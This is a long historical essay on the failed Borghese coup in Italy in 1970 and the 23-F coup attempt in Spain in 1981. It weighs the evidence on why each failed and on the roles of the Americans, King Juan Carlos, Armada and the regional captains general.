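Borghese died in Spain in August 1974 without publicly giving a convincing explanation for the recall. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia, he said that his men had gathered to protest against a visit by the Yugoslav leader Tito and had gone home because of heavy rain. This does not explain why they had been loading guns at the Interior Ministry. No court settled on a reason for the recall, though the prosecutor Claudio Vitalone said that his office had considered "the possible reasons" (l'Unità, 1975).

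The earliest explanation for the coup's failure is that the expected soldiers did not come. Borghese gave it himself that night, when he blamed the officers at the Defence Ministry. Seven weeks later Antonino Di Spirito, a disappointed member of the Front, told Rome's police that about 300 armed civilians had come to the capital to seize key points while army units carried out the coup, but that the army units had never appeared. In March 1971 the SID attributed the failure to disagreements and second thoughts among the plotters, though it was also trying to play down the affair.

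American reports from before the attempt support this account. In September 1970 the embassy's military attaché, Colonel James Clavio, heard from his sources that Borghese had 5,000 activists but little backing in the armed forces, except perhaps in the navy. The missing officers may have made promises and then refused to keep them, as some of Challe's colonels did. They may also have promised much less than Borghese told his followers, in which case they refused nothing. Borghese had an obvious reason to blame absent officers, because his own men were demanding an explanation.

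A second possibility is that someone warned Borghese that the authorities knew. Tonietto reports that the SID and the Interior Ministry's intelligence office learned during the night of some kind of action against the ministry. The evidence that this news reached Borghese is a typed letter from 1974 that bears his signature. According to the letter, a SID colonel discovered the mobilisation and alerted Saragat and the Communist Party. The head of the SID, General Vito Miceli, then stalled before calling Clavio and an associate of Andreotti. The Americans withdrew their support, and an "A", presumably Andreotti, ordered the plotters to stop.

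The letter survives only as a photocopy, so nobody can prove that Borghese wrote it. The historian Aldo Giannuli, who examined it for magistrates in Brescia, found its style and contents consistent with Borghese or someone close to him. But the writer admits that the account cannot be entirely truthful because of the pending trials. There is reasonably good evidence that the state learned of the attempt that night, but only weak evidence that a leak caused the recall.

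The most elaborate explanation is that Borghese discovered a trap, in which the state would let the neo-fascists begin and then use its own emergency plan to suppress them. Moderate conservatives could then use the crisis to take stronger powers and move against the left as well. The main witness for this is Amos Spiazzi, an army officer from Verona with links to Ordine Nuovo. In 1983 he told the parliamentary inquiry into the P2 lodge that he had received an order that night to carry out the "Esigenza Triangolo", or "Triangle Requirement", a plan to mobilise trusted soldiers against a communist rising. He set out with his men for Sesto San Giovanni, an industrial town near Milan, but heard on the way that the operation was only an exercise. He claimed that Andreotti had stopped both this operation and Borghese's.

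Spiazzi's own details weaken the claim that the mobilisation was a trap. Sesto San Giovanni was a target for an operation against the left, whereas Borghese's men were in Rome. In testimony printed by the Camera dei deputati, Spiazzi also said that the organisation behind the order had always been "anti-communist". Ferro, who served under him, remembered that their task was to support the coup. If Spiazzi and Ferro are right about the mobilisation, the emergency plan looks more like the military help that Borghese was waiting for than a trap.

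The evidence for a trap is the weakest of the three, though some of Borghese's allies did fear one beforehand. Avanguardia Nazionale's original orders were to hold a ministry until dawn and then hand it over to regular troops. According to a confidential report of about 1972, its leaders suspected that the real aim might be to destroy the extreme right, and they demanded a different role. In 1973 Guido Giannettini, a right-wing journalist and SID informer, claimed that Federico Umberto D'Amato of the Interior Ministry's intelligence office had backed the coup in order to make it fail and gain a hold over the people involved. The idea was therefore circulating long before Spiazzi testified. But nobody sprang a trap. The men replaced the guns and went home, and the Front met undisturbed in January to expel Borghese from his own organisation.

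The nine members also raise the possibility that Borghese, or people behind him, never meant to complete the coup, and that the mobilisation was a warning to the political class, continuing the method of 1964. Paolo Aleandri, a neo-fascist, told the P2 inquiry that he had heard something similar from Fabio De Felice, a right-wing extremist close to Gelli. According to Aleandri, De Felice said that Gelli had cancelled the operation because the Carabinieri were no longer available and American support was uncertain, and that Gelli later used the affair for blackmail. The nine members leave the question open. Tonietto thinks two factions within the establishment probably agreed to halt the coup, but he has no document recording an agreement.

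Aleandri also described how the plotters hoped to avoid refusals. A few Carabinieri officers who knew about the coup would send a signal, and commanders across Italy would then take sealed anti-insurrection plans from their safes and carry them out. Most of these commanders would have believed they were defending the state against a rising, so they would have had little reason to refuse. Aleandri heard this second-hand, but the plan would have been a sensible answer to the problem that defeated Challe, whose commanders knew exactly what he was asking of them.

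### How much the Americans knew

The August telegrams prove that American officials knew about Borghese's plans, opposed them and warned the Italian government. When Borghese visited the embassy in January 1970, he met only a second secretary, who received him coolly. The available American documents do not cover the last weeks before the attempt, so it is possible that American officials later changed their minds.

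The case for American support depends on participants' accounts. Adriano Monti, a doctor who led the group from Rieti, claimed in a 2006 memoir that Fenwich had passed on conditions from Herbert Klein, an aide to President Nixon. No Americans were to take part, all the armed services had to join, a Christian Democrat trusted by Washington had to head the government, and elections without the Communists had to follow within a year. Monti said the only name that came back was Andreotti's. Tonietto points out that Monti's account does not fit the embassy's hostility, although he could have been dealing with people the ambassador didn't know about.

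In another story, Fenwich was in Orlandini's yard that night, trying to telephone Nixon through the NATO base at Naples, but the call got no further than the base. The investigating judge dropped the case against Fenwich. Carlo Digilio, a witness from Venice, said much later that he had reported on the preparations to the NATO command at Verona. Papers of the Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati also record his claim that he had discussed a training camp for forty group leaders with an American captain there. None of this shows that Washington ordered or cancelled the coup. The plotters cared what Washington thought, and an American refusal could have deterred some of them. But the only refusal on record is Martin's in August, and they still went ahead in December.

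### A coup the public did not hear about

Borghese's men came and went during the night, and Italians knew nothing about it for 99 days. On 17 March 1971 *Paese Sera*, a Rome newspaper close to the Communist Party, reported the coup on its front page, along with prosecutors' orders to arrest the Front's leaders. Borghese escaped to Spain. His coup is very weak evidence for the power of public resistance, because nobody went on strike against it and no conscript is known to have disobeyed an order to join it.

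It also isn't evidence that resistance would have failed. The plotters seem to have expected some resistance, since they planned to hold the power stations and telephone exchanges and had ships ready to deport people from Rome. According to Digilio, 600 men in Venice were to keep the lagoon's boats running and prevent a counter-rising. Fear of a strike like the German one of 1920 may have made some officers reluctant to join, but neither Borghese nor Di Spirito mentions it in their explanations.

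When the German ministers fled Berlin in 1920, they left behind a call for a strike. The Italian officials who learned of an action against the Interior Ministry on the night of the Borghese coup in 1970 did not warn the public. When the story came out in March 1971, a senior SID officer proposed sending a report on the Front to the relevant authorities, but Miceli refused.

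## Spain, 1977–1981: General Armada's plan for a soft coup

General Alfonso Armada, a former secretary to King Juan Carlos I, planned to become prime minister of a government that included nearly all the parties. His plan combined the two Italian methods. He wanted parliament to accept a different government under pressure from the armed forces, as President Segni had in 1964, and he needed a small group to create an emergency that would bring the army in, as Borghese had in 1970. In the final version of the plan, the deputies would vote for Armada while armed Civil Guards held them captive.

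### Why officers were willing to listen

Franco died in November 1975, and in July 1976 the king made Adolfo Suárez prime minister. On 8 September Suárez met the senior commanders of the three services to win their consent to reform, and promised them that the Communist Party would remain illegal. He legalised it on 9 April 1977 without consulting the military ministers. The navy minister resigned two days later, and the army's lieutenant generals drafted a harsh note rejecting the decision. Officers felt betrayed and never trusted the government again, according to *Militares y civiles*, Muñoz Bolaños's overview of the plots of these years.

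The army still did not act as a whole, partly because its high command was no longer united. Suárez's deputy for defence, General Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, had begun to promote officers for loyalty to the reforms instead of seniority. Those he passed over included Jaime Milans del Bosch, one of the army's most admired generals.

In the election of June 1977 Suárez's party, the Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD), won 165 seats. The conservative party with which most officers identified won 16. Suárez then worked on a constitution with the left and the regional nationalists, and began to give the regions self-government. That October Manuel Fernández-Monzón, a major on the general staff, wrote in a report to Gutiérrez Mellado that the average Spanish officer was very sensitive about regional autonomy and would be happy to see liberal democracy disappear.

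The Basque separatist group ETA gave them a more immediate grievance. It killed 92 people in 1980, and GRAPO, a smaller armed group, killed six, according to Muñoz Bolaños's *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*. The attacks hit soldiers and police especially hard. Unemployment rose from 250,000 in 1975 to almost 1.6 million in 1981, when inflation was 15 per cent. The UCD was also breaking up, and Suárez won a Socialist motion of no confidence in May 1980 but was much weaker afterwards.

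Antonio Tejero, a lieutenant colonel of the Civil Guard who had served in the Basque Country, had already tried to use this anger to start a coup. In November 1978 he planned to capture the cabinet during a meeting at the prime minister's residence, and expected the garrisons to follow. The plot became known as Operation Galaxia, after the café where the plotters met. It failed because Major Manuel Vidal Francés, one of the officers at the meetings, reported it to his superior two days before the planned date.

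General José Juste, who commanded the Brunete armoured division outside Madrid, presided over the court martial. It sentenced Tejero to seven months and a day, and its judgment came close to excusing him on the grounds of his love for Spain. He had already served that time and went free the same day, 7 May 1980. Other officers could see that a failed plot would be punished lightly, and Tejero began planning to seize the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament.

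### The first version: a vote of no confidence

Civilians had been looking for a way to replace Suárez since the summer of 1977. A circle of conservatives around the monarchist journalist Luis María Ansón first considered businessmen and former ministers, but Suárez would not step down. In the autumn of 1979 they began to fear that the army would act on its own, and settled on Armada. Muñoz Bolaños calls this plan the "Armada solution". Armada would lead a government of national unity with ministers from every party, even the Communists, except the nationalists. It would end the political instability, amend the constitution to reduce the regions' powers, defeat terrorism and deal with the economic crisis.

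Armada could have carried out his plan lawfully. *El desenlace del 23-F a través de la teoría de juegos* (Pinilla García, 2025) describes a report by an unnamed constitutional lawyer that Armada sent to the royal palace in October 1980. The report proposed a second motion of no confidence in which the leader of the opposition would not put himself forward. Congress would instead choose a prime minister from outside the parties, perhaps a historian, a professor or a general. Sabino Fernández Campo, who had succeeded Armada as the king's secretary and received the report on the king's behalf, said in 2009 that the post was meant for Armada.

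In the autumn of 1980 Armada, then military governor of Lleida in Catalonia, had lunch at the mayor's house with Enrique Múgica, a leading Socialist. Múgica later testified that Armada had alluded to a coalition of Socialists and the UCD under an independent, but had not proposed himself as its leader or suggested anything unconstitutional. Múgica had good reason to play the conversation down. The Catalan president Jordi Pujol recalled in his memoirs that in August 1980 Múgica himself had raised the idea of forcing Suárez out and installing an officer "with a democratic mindset". Both accounts appear in Ara's *Everything we still don't know about February 23rd* (2026).

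Carlos Ferrer Salat, the head of the employers' federation, called one version of the idea "Operation De Gaulle" in a private note of December 1980. He wrote that the Socialists seemed to approve and that "A.A." seemed to agree, if necessary. His papers also contain an anonymous legal opinion, dated January 1981, which García Crespo published in *Enero de 1981*. Article 8 of the constitution makes the armed forces responsible for protecting Spain's territory and constitutional order, while Article 97 puts the government in charge of defence. The writer of the opinion ranked Article 8 higher because it is in the constitution's opening title. The writer concluded that if the army and the government came into conflict, the king could use his power under Article 56 to "arbitrate" and promote a new government. That government would need parliament's support and the army's trust, which the writer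 thought it would have if the prime minister were a soldier.

The comparison with de Gaulle's return in 1958 overstated the standing of Armada, whose prestige was mostly among conservatives. García Crespo also thinks it is an exaggeration to speak of a planned operation at this stage. He found no documents showing that Ferrer Salat was in contact with Armada, and none of the people whom Armada later listed as ministers has admitted agreeing to serve. Armada may have mistaken polite interest for support, as General Challe did with some of his colonels in Algeria.

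### The second version: an emergency

Suárez resigned on 29 January 1981, so the plotters could no longer remove him by a vote of no confidence. Pinilla García thinks he resigned partly to defeat the plan and partly because he had lost the king's support. Suárez repeatedly denied that he had resigned because of the risk of a coup. The king nominated Leopoldo Calvo Sotelo of the UCD to succeed him. On Friday 20 February Calvo Sotelo fell short of the 176 votes he needed, and Congress was to vote again on Monday.

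In the other version of the plan, an emergency would force the party leaders to accept Armada. Tejero could create one by seizing Congress. Milans del Bosch, by now the captain general, or regional commander, in Valencia, connected the two men. He shared Armada's aristocratic and monarchist background and had fought beside him in the Soviet Union, in the division that Franco sent to help the Germans. He also had friends on the far right, where Armada was less comfortable.

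Armada visited Milans in Valencia on 16 November 1980 and 10 January 1981. He asked Milans to bring the other military plots under control and to prepare the army in case the emergency version became necessary. They were therefore already discussing the use of force before Suárez resigned. On 18 or 19 January (historians differ), Milans met the leading plotters in Madrid and went through the plans for Tejero's raid and the occupation of the capital. On 31 January, Milans's deputy chief of staff met Colonel José Ignacio San Martín, chief of staff of the Brunete division and leader of a separate group of plotting colonels.

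Most of what historians know about these conversations comes from men whom the courts later convicted. Muñoz Bolaños worked from a copy of the case file given to him by Tejero's lawyer, Ángel López-Montero. The file is a genuine court record, but it relies heavily on the defendants' accounts of what they said to each other in private. Tejero and Milans had reason to claim that they had obeyed orders, and Armada had reason to deny giving any.

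Muñoz Bolaños reconstructs the intended sequence as follows. The last column adds the people who could have stopped each step by refusing.

| Step | Intended action | People who had to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tejero captures the deputies and the cabinet during the vote on Calvo Sotelo, without bloodshed | Tejero's Civil Guards |
| 2 | Milans takes control of the Valencia region and urges the other captains general to do the same in theirs | The ten other captains general |
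| 3 | The Brunete division occupies Madrid, on the pretext of keeping order | The division's commander and regiments |
| 4 | Armada goes to the Zarzuela, the king's palace, and the joint chiefs of staff announce that they are assuming power | The king and the joint chiefs |
| 5 | Armada goes to Congress with their backing, and the deputies elect him prime minister | Tejero and most of the deputies |
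| 6 | Tejero leaves for a country that has no extradition treaty with Spain, with his finances secure | Tejero |

The Supreme Court's 1983 judgment, which Pinilla García quotes, also describes a single coordinated plan centred on Congress, Valencia, the Brunete division and the palace.

Each move would have given the next group a reason to go along. Once Tejero held the cabinet, the joint chiefs would be the only national body still able to act, so a commander could treat their announcement as a lawful order. The Brunete was the most powerful unit in the army, and hesitant captains general would take its tanks in the capital as a sign that the coup was already winning. General Luis Torres Rojas, a former commander whom the division greatly respected, was to help San Martín get it moving. Milans had only to ask the other captains general to put troops on the streets while the country had no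 government, and a general who would have refused to join a rebellion might well have agreed to that.

### How the plotters used the king's name

Armada told Milans that the king supported the operation, and Milans told the other plotters. At his trial Milans said he had favoured occupying Congress because he thought the king was behind it. The claim let him tell monarchist officers that they were obeying their commander-in-chief rather than mutinying, so they had much less reason to wait for other generals to move first. De Gaulle had used his authority in the opposite way in 1961, when he told conscripts that they could obey him by refusing their officers' orders.

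The main weakness of the claim that the king backed the operation was that any general could ring the palace and ask. The plan therefore put Armada at the king's side, where he could press the king to accept what had happened. According to Tejero, Armada told him this in a Madrid flat on the evening of Saturday 21 February. Armada said that the king supported the operation but was fickle, so he preferred to be at the palace "holding him". If Tejero remembered correctly, Armada was unsure of the king two days before the coup, even while claiming his support.

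Armada denied that the meeting took place, and the courts did not treat it as proven. Tejero said that Major José Luis Cortina, of the defence intelligence service CESID, had driven him there, after telling him the night before that the raid could go ahead. Cortina denied having met Tejero. But the flat at the address Tejero gave belonged to a man who had founded a company with Cortina, and Pinilla García thinks this makes Tejero's story credible. The flat's ownership is fairly good evidence of a connection with Cortina, but it is weaker evidence that Armada was there and no evidence of what he said.

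### Partners who wanted different governments

Armada told politicians that his government would respect the constitution in full, but he told Milans that the constitution would survive only as a façade, with the regions under tight control and a harsher fight against terrorism. Milans went along with this, although Pinilla García thinks he would have preferred a military junta under the king. San Martín was not a monarchist and disliked putting his own group's plans aside, but he accepted Milans's instructions. Tejero wanted a military dictatorship.

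Some plotters cared little whether the king survived. An unsigned report from November 1980, which the Spanish government declassified in 2026, describes a group with links to Operation Galaxia. According to Ara's *A group of coup plotters with links to Tejero planned to kill* (2026), this group planned to stop the king from escaping and to spare his life only if he accepted the new regime. Armada and Milans wanted to absorb such plots partly to protect the Crown.

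At the January meeting, Milans did not tell the hardliners who would be in the government, because he knew he would lose their support. According to later accounts, Armada's list of ministers had the Socialist leader Felipe González as a deputy prime minister and two Communists in charge of labour and the economy. Armada denied at his trial that the list existed. If the accounts are right, Tejero's seizure of parliament was meant to put Communists in the cabinet, less than four years after the legalisation of their party had outraged the army.

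Keeping this from Tejero was a serious flaw because of the fifth step. Armada had to get past Tejero's men to address the deputies, so Tejero would learn about the government when he could most easily prevent it. When Armada showed him the list that night, Tejero refused to let him into the chamber. But if Armada had told him earlier, Tejero would probably not have carried out the raid. A cabinet without the left might have satisfied Tejero, but it would have given Socialist and Communist deputies no reason to vote for Armada.

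Muñoz Bolaños also blames Tejero's ignorance for the violence of the raid, in which his men fired shots inside the chamber. His ignorance explains less here, since Tejero said that Cortina had told him to avoid bloodshed, though he may not have understood why Armada needed this. Even after a quiet raid, deputies under armed guard could not have legitimately elected a prime minister. In 1958 the French parliament had at least voted for de Gaulle while the paratroopers were still in Corsica.

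Pinilla García has tried to measure how well the plan suited the people involved. He divides them into three groups (hardline officers, Armada, and the constitutional parties together with the king) and asks whether each accepted a UCD government, a government of national unity, the monarchy and the constitution. Each possible outcome scores a point for every answer it matches, up to 12, and an undecided group counts as a match either way. Outcomes that suit some groups much better than others lose points. Both versions of Armada's government come top, with 10.3 points, and fall to about 9 once the hardliners reject national unity. The Calvo Sotelo government that took office scores 6.7.

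The score is high because it counts the hardliners as undecided about a government of national unity, when Milans had not told them what it would include. Tejero had not agreed to consider Communist ministers. The score therefore overstates the support for Armada's plan, and much of that support would have disappeared as soon as Armada explained what he wanted.

### What the king knew beforehand

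In the official account, the far right was to blame for a disorderly coup in which three separate actions by Tejero, Milans and Armada came together, and the king had no part in it. In his recent memoirs, Juan Carlos says Armada betrayed him by organising the coup behind his back. The writers Jesús Palacios and Pilar Urbano argue instead that the king instigated the operation to get rid of Suárez. Muñoz Bolaños rejects both accounts. He thinks conservative civilians and soldiers had been working towards the Armada solution for years, and that the king had "limited knowledge" of it.

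The claim that the king instigated the coup fits poorly with its timing, because Suárez had already resigned more than three weeks before 23 February. García Crespo adds that if the king, the UCD's leaders and the other parties had all agreed on Armada, they could have made him prime minister as soon as Suárez resigned, and Suárez could not have stopped them alone. The king nominated Calvo Sotelo instead. Anyone who believes the king instigated the coup has to explain why he passed over this lawful opportunity and then supported an armed raid to achieve the same result.

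The testimony for royal approval is also weak. Milans said Armada had promised him that the king knew about the coup, but the court did not believe this, as Ara's opinion piece *Let me tell you* points out. Tejero told his family that the king was among those "behind" it, according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*. He may well have believed this, but by his own account he heard it from Armada and Cortina. All the evidence that Armada had the king's approval therefore originated with people who needed others to believe it.

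The evidence that the king knew about the lawful version is much better. Armada and Fernández Campo, who were on opposite sides during the coup, both confirmed that the 1980 report went to the palace. If the king read it, he would have learned that people close to Armada wanted a government of national unity, perhaps under a general, but not that anyone intended to seize parliament. Muñoz Bolaños's position is the most convincing of the three if "limited knowledge" means knowledge of this political scheme, but much less convincing if it means knowledge of the raid.

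The king's dealings with Armada that February are harder to interpret. On 3 February Armada became deputy chief of the army staff, which brought him from Lleida to Madrid. The king may have wanted him nearby to lead the new government, or may have been consoling him after deciding to back a UCD prime minister instead. Pinilla García holds that the Crown arranged the appointment, but says there is no evidence to show which motive it had. Diari Catalunya's *Declassified 23F documents reveal split between King Juan Carlos I and General* reports that the two men also met privately at Baqueira, in the Pyrenees, 17 days before the coup. The king may have warned Armada or encouraged him, and Ara notes that no record survives of any meetings between them around that time.

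In recordings from the 1990s, the king remarks with amusement that Armada spent seven years in prison and never said a word. His amusement is odd, given that Armada had betrayed him, and it suggests that Armada had something to keep quiet about, though this may have been only their embarrassing conversations about replacing Suárez. The papers declassified in 2026 do not settle the matter. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) reports that they favour the king's account of the night but contain almost nothing about the preceding plot.

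## Spain, 23–24 February 1981: the captains general, the king's calls and his broadcast

General Armada's plan needed the king, the joint chiefs of staff and ten captains general to go along with it within hours. Only the first step, seizing the Congress of Deputies, depended solely on the men who carried it out. At 18:22 on Monday 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Tejero burst into the chamber during the vote on Calvo Sotelo and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. He had almost 200 Civil Guards with him, according to de Andrés in *«¡Quieto todo el mundo!»*. The radio was carrying the vote live. Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono (2026) report in *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* that King Juan Carlos was listening at the Zarzuela palace.

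### The palace and the Brunete division

Much of what historians know about the king's evening comes from his secretary, Sabino Fernández Campo. The newspaper Diario 16 printed his statement to the investigators in *Sumario del 23-F* (1981). He had good reason to portray the king favourably, but he gave times and names that other witnesses could contradict.

One of his first calls was to General Juste of the Brunete division. When Fernández Campo asked about the mood among the troops, Juste asked whether Armada was at the palace. Fernández Campo said no, and Juste asked whether they were expecting him. "He is neither here nor are we expecting him," Fernández Campo replied. Juste said that this changed the situation. With two questions, he had checked the plotters' claim that they had the king's support, and the answers contradicted it.

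At about seven the king spoke to General José Gabeiras, the chief of the army staff, and then to Armada, Gabeiras's deputy. Armada offered to come to the palace and explain what was happening. The king, who already knew about Juste's question, told Armada to stay at his post. Armada asked again several times during the night, but the palace refused each time, so he could influence the king only by telephone.

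Most of the Brunete division stayed in barracks, but a cavalry unit occupied the state television building. Fernández Campo discovered this after noticing that the head of the broadcaster was talking strangely on the telephone. The head of the royal household rang the unit's colonel, who promised to withdraw his men. Later that night Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada slipped out of the division with a military police unit and joined Tejero in Congress. Juste's decision kept the tanks off the streets of Madrid, but he did not control every officer.

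In Valencia, General Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets and issued a proclamation. The palace had trouble reaching him, and the king got through at about eight. Milans said he was at the king's orders and had taken measures to keep the peace, then asked the king to speak to Armada. In his statement, Fernández Campo mentions no order to withdraw the tanks during this call. Milans later told the court that nobody had forbidden him to continue with the task Armada had given him, and Muñoz Bolaños agrees that nobody disowned Milans that evening.

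Also at about eight, Fernández Campo rang Tejero and told him to give up. Tejero answered that he took orders only from Milans. Fernández Campo asked him several times why he had used the king's name, and Tejero hung up.

The joint chiefs came closer than Juste to playing their part in the plan. According to Muñoz Bolaños, they drafted an announcement that they were assuming power, and the king favoured it until his secretary, Fernández Campo, explained that it would make the armed forces look like masters of the country. Muñoz Bolaños's source for this is his own earlier book. The king might also have seen the announcement simply as a way to fill the gap while the cabinet was held captive. If the account is right, the king did not see every danger at once, and his secretary's advice mattered a great deal. The historian Chueca, in Orain's *What changes the documents of the coup d'état?* (2026),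 also stresses Fernández Campo's influence. He thinks the secretary reminded the king of his grandfather Alfonso XIII, who supported General Primo de Rivera's coup in 1923 and lost the throne a few years later.

The palace and the joint chiefs turned instead to the junior ministers and senior officials who had not been in Congress. This group met at the Interior Ministry as a temporary government. The ministers were prisoners, unlike Ebert's in 1920, so the committee gave governors and police chiefs someone else to obey. Muñoz Bolaños says the ministry's under-secretary chaired it, whereas Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) names Francisco Laína, the director of state security, who in any case gave many of the orders.

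### General Quintana Lacaci's note

General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain general in Madrid, wrote a short judgement of each of the eleven regional commanders during the coup. The newspaper El País published the note in 1991, and Muñoz Bolaños has transcribed it.

| Command | Captain general | What Quintana Lacaci wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, Madrid | Quintana Lacaci | Lawful, loyal to the king |
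| 2nd, Seville | Merry Gordon | "Thanks to Urrutia"; waiting for the others before joining |
| 3rd, Valencia | Milans del Bosch | Risen |
| 4th, Barcelona | Pascual Galmés | Difficult, waiting; lawful at heart, but if the 5th joins, the 4th does too |
| 5th, Zaragoza | Elícegui | Only rang to see what Quintana Lacaci would do, because "something would have to be done" |
| 6th, Burgos | Polanco | Completely lawful and loyal to the king |
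| 7th, Valladolid | Campano | Many doubts; wanted to do more than raise the alert level |
| 8th, La Coruña | Fernández Posse | Lawful at heart; if the 6th joins, he would too |
| 9th, Granada | Delgado | Completely loyal |
| Balearic Islands | De la Torre | Waiting to see what happened; would join Milans |
| Canary Islands | González del Yerro | Doubts; loyal once he learned of Milans's leading role and Armada's ambition |

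According to the note, one commander had risen, three were firmly loyal, and the other seven wavered or would act depending on events or colleagues. The entry for Seville fits Granovetter's idea of a threshold fairly well, but in the entries for Barcelona and La Coruña, the commander's conduct depended on what a particular colleague did, not on how many others rose. Fernández Posse could have done nothing even if five other regions had risen, as long as Burgos stayed loyal.

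Taken literally, the note suggests that the revolt could have spread to six of the eleven commands. If Zaragoza had joined Valencia, Barcelona would have followed. The Balearics already leaned towards Milans, which would have made four. Seville and Valladolid might then have decided that enough of the others had moved. La Coruña and Burgos would have stayed out, as would González del Yerro, who disliked the men in charge. Madrid would also have been among the five commands opposing Milans, and the split would probably have led to civil war.

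The first commander in this chain was Antonio Elícegui in Zaragoza. But he had telephoned Quintana Lacaci in Madrid to find out what Quintana Lacaci was going to do, so the commander in Barcelona was watching a man who was himself watching Madrid. Pinilla García explains the plotters' failure similarly. They had counted on a domino effect, which he thinks never started because the Brunete division did not occupy Madrid. With only eleven generals, one man's caution could matter a great deal, as we would expect from Macy and Evtushenko's model.

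The note is still one man's judgement of his colleagues, based largely on telephone calls. Generals who were unsure of each other had reason to sound more loyal, or more sympathetic to the coup, than they were. Quintana Lacaci also rated himself favourably. He later said he would have sent troops out to defend the law if the king had asked, according to *Apoyo militar a la Constitución*, a newspaper editorial that praised him for it.

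The entries may not all describe the same moment either. When Quintana Lacaci wrote about the Canaries, he already knew that Armada wanted to be prime minister, and Armada first offered himself to the palace at about nine. So at least that entry probably dates from later in the evening, when a wavering general could already see that Madrid was quiet.

Some independent evidence supports the note. Between 7 and 9 February, Milans had met Merry Gordon, Elícegui, Campano and De la Torre in Madrid, four of the seven captains general whom Quintana Lacaci later described as undecided. Milans also met Quintana Lacaci's chief of staff, whom he expected to mobilise Madrid for him. This suggests that Milans had little hope of support from Quintana Lacaci himself.

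The evidence on González del Yerro is more mixed. He told Fernández Campo early on that he was loyal and that the events in Valencia were a great mistake. Milans testified that the Canaries command had called the coup an outrage from the start. Yet according to Quintana Lacaci, he asked why Armada should lead the government and not some other soldier, meaning himself. Catalan News reports that an unsigned document the government declassified in 2026 names him as the leader of a second rising planned for June 1981. If the document is reliable, he may have refused to join the February coup because he disliked its leaders rather than coups in general.

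### What Elícegui did in Zaragoza

Elícegui was the kind of commander the plotters needed. In October 1980 he had told his officers that the army might soon have to step forward again to put the country right. He also had unusual forces at hand, because parts of the Brunete division were on exercise at San Gregorio, near Zaragoza, with more than 100 tanks and 18 self-propelled guns. Two of the officers running the exercise were close to Colonel San Martín, one of the leading plotters.

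Muñoz Bolaños has reconstructed the evening mainly from statements in the court file. Soon after the assault, Milans rang Elícegui to say that there would be a massacre in Congress unless they prevented it, and that he was about to issue a manifesto. Elícegui replied that he first had to find out what was going on. At about half past seven he told Gabeiras that he would confine his troops to barracks, except for some 300 men helping at a student sports tournament. Officers then filled Elícegui's headquarters and asked what to do. According to a Civil Guard commander who was there, those from the Brunete division pressed their colleagues to take troops onto the streets.

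The king rang Elícegui at about eight. By Elícegui's account, the king said that people were using his name falsely and that he had authorised nothing. He also told Elícegui to work with the civil governors, obey only the joint chiefs, and ring the palace if he doubted an order.

Elícegui then summoned the civil governor, Francisco Javier Minondo, to his headquarters. Minondo refused because Laína had told him not to leave his post. Elícegui rang Laína and claimed that the king wanted the meeting, though the king had not said so. Minondo went, and afterwards told the Civil Guard commander that they had almost hit him.

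Gabeiras's order to keep the troops in barracks arrived at about nine. Five minutes later, Brunete units left their quarters near San Gregorio. General Pascual Galmés rang from Barcelona to ask about them, which fits Quintana Lacaci's note. Elícegui told him that the units had no ammunition and that nothing was happening. The governor and the Civil Guard asked the regional air force commander to stop the units. The commander supported the government, but told them only to keep him informed. The units went back at about half past nine.

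Nobody has established why they returned. Muñoz Bolaños suggests that Elícegui gave up because no captain general outside Valencia had done the same, or because Armada was then reviving his own plan. The first reason fits what Elícegui later told Armada, which was that he was doing nothing but that leaving Milans on his own seemed a dirty trick. He apparently wanted the coup to succeed but was unwilling to be the second general to join it.

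Armada gave another reason twenty years later. He said Merry Gordon, Elícegui and Campano thought Milans was brave and good company over a drink, but not fit to lead a coup. Commanders who were waiting for each other to move also needed to believe that the first to do so was competent.

Elícegui's testimony contains some obvious inventions. He claimed that the king rang at nine the next morning to thank him, speaking to him directly "for the first time", over the army's telephone network. This contradicts his account of the king's call at eight the evening before, and the palace had no line on that network. He also claimed to have asked González del Yerro to talk Milans out of the coup, which neither man confirmed. The evening call is more credible, because Fernández Campo also says that the king spoke to all the commands himself.

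Muñoz Bolaños uses the case to dispute the usual story that the king gave orders and everyone outside Valencia obeyed. He thinks the coup failed because the army was divided and the generals who favoured it would not risk fighting their colleagues. Most of them had taken part in the rising of 1936 and knew that such a division could lead to civil war. The timing in Zaragoza supports him, since tanks moved there an hour after the king's call and minutes after Gabeiras's order. But the king's calls probably did much to create the division. The captains general in Madrid, Burgos and Granada would not move against the king, and Elícegui and Pascual Galmés could find that out by telephone. In another article, Muñoz Bolaños credits Gabeiras with stopping many generals from mobilising their commands for the plotters, as they had wanted to do.

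General Luis Pinilla, the director of the military academy in Zaragoza, was a convinced democrat, but his head of studies favoured the coup. Pinilla feared that his officers would remove him. None did, and he let members of the academy band go into town to play in an evening of light opera.

### Armada's visit to Congress

The king spoke to Armada again at about nine and then passed the telephone to Fernández Campo. Armada said that the situation was worse than it looked, that other regions might follow Valencia, and that the siege of Congress might end in a massacre. He offered to go there in the king's name to free the hostages, and to serve as prime minister if necessary. Fernández Campo, with the king beside him, replied that Armada could act only on his own account and must not use the king's name. When Fernández Campo asked how he would get in, Armada said he had a password, which he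 had learned through Milans.

Fernández Campo told this story differently in later years. In the 1981 statement he said he had pointed out the difficulties and asked Armada to think calmly before deciding. In a later interview, which Pinilla García quotes, he remembered saying "well, go then" and telling Armada that he could offer himself as prime minister or whatever he liked. He explained that the palace had begun to suspect Armada knew what Tejero's men were there to do, and that it would have been responsible if it had refused and shooting had started. Pinilla García places this permission at about a quarter to midnight and calls it tacit royal backing.

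The king and his secretary allowed Armada, a general they had good reason to distrust, to propose himself as prime minister to captive deputies. That goes further than the 1981 statement admits, but "backing" is probably too strong a word for it. If they had wanted him to lead a government, they could have let him speak for the king, as he had been claiming to do for months.

Armada reached Congress between midnight and a quarter to one. Tejero complained that Armada was late and asked what the political solution was. Armada showed him the list of ministers, which included Socialists and Communists. Tejero called it a botched job, said that he had not stormed Congress for this, and barred Armada from the chamber. Armada hinted that a call to the king could settle the matter, but this did not change Tejero's mind. At ten past one Armada told the officials handling the crisis from the Palace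 Hotel opposite that he had failed.

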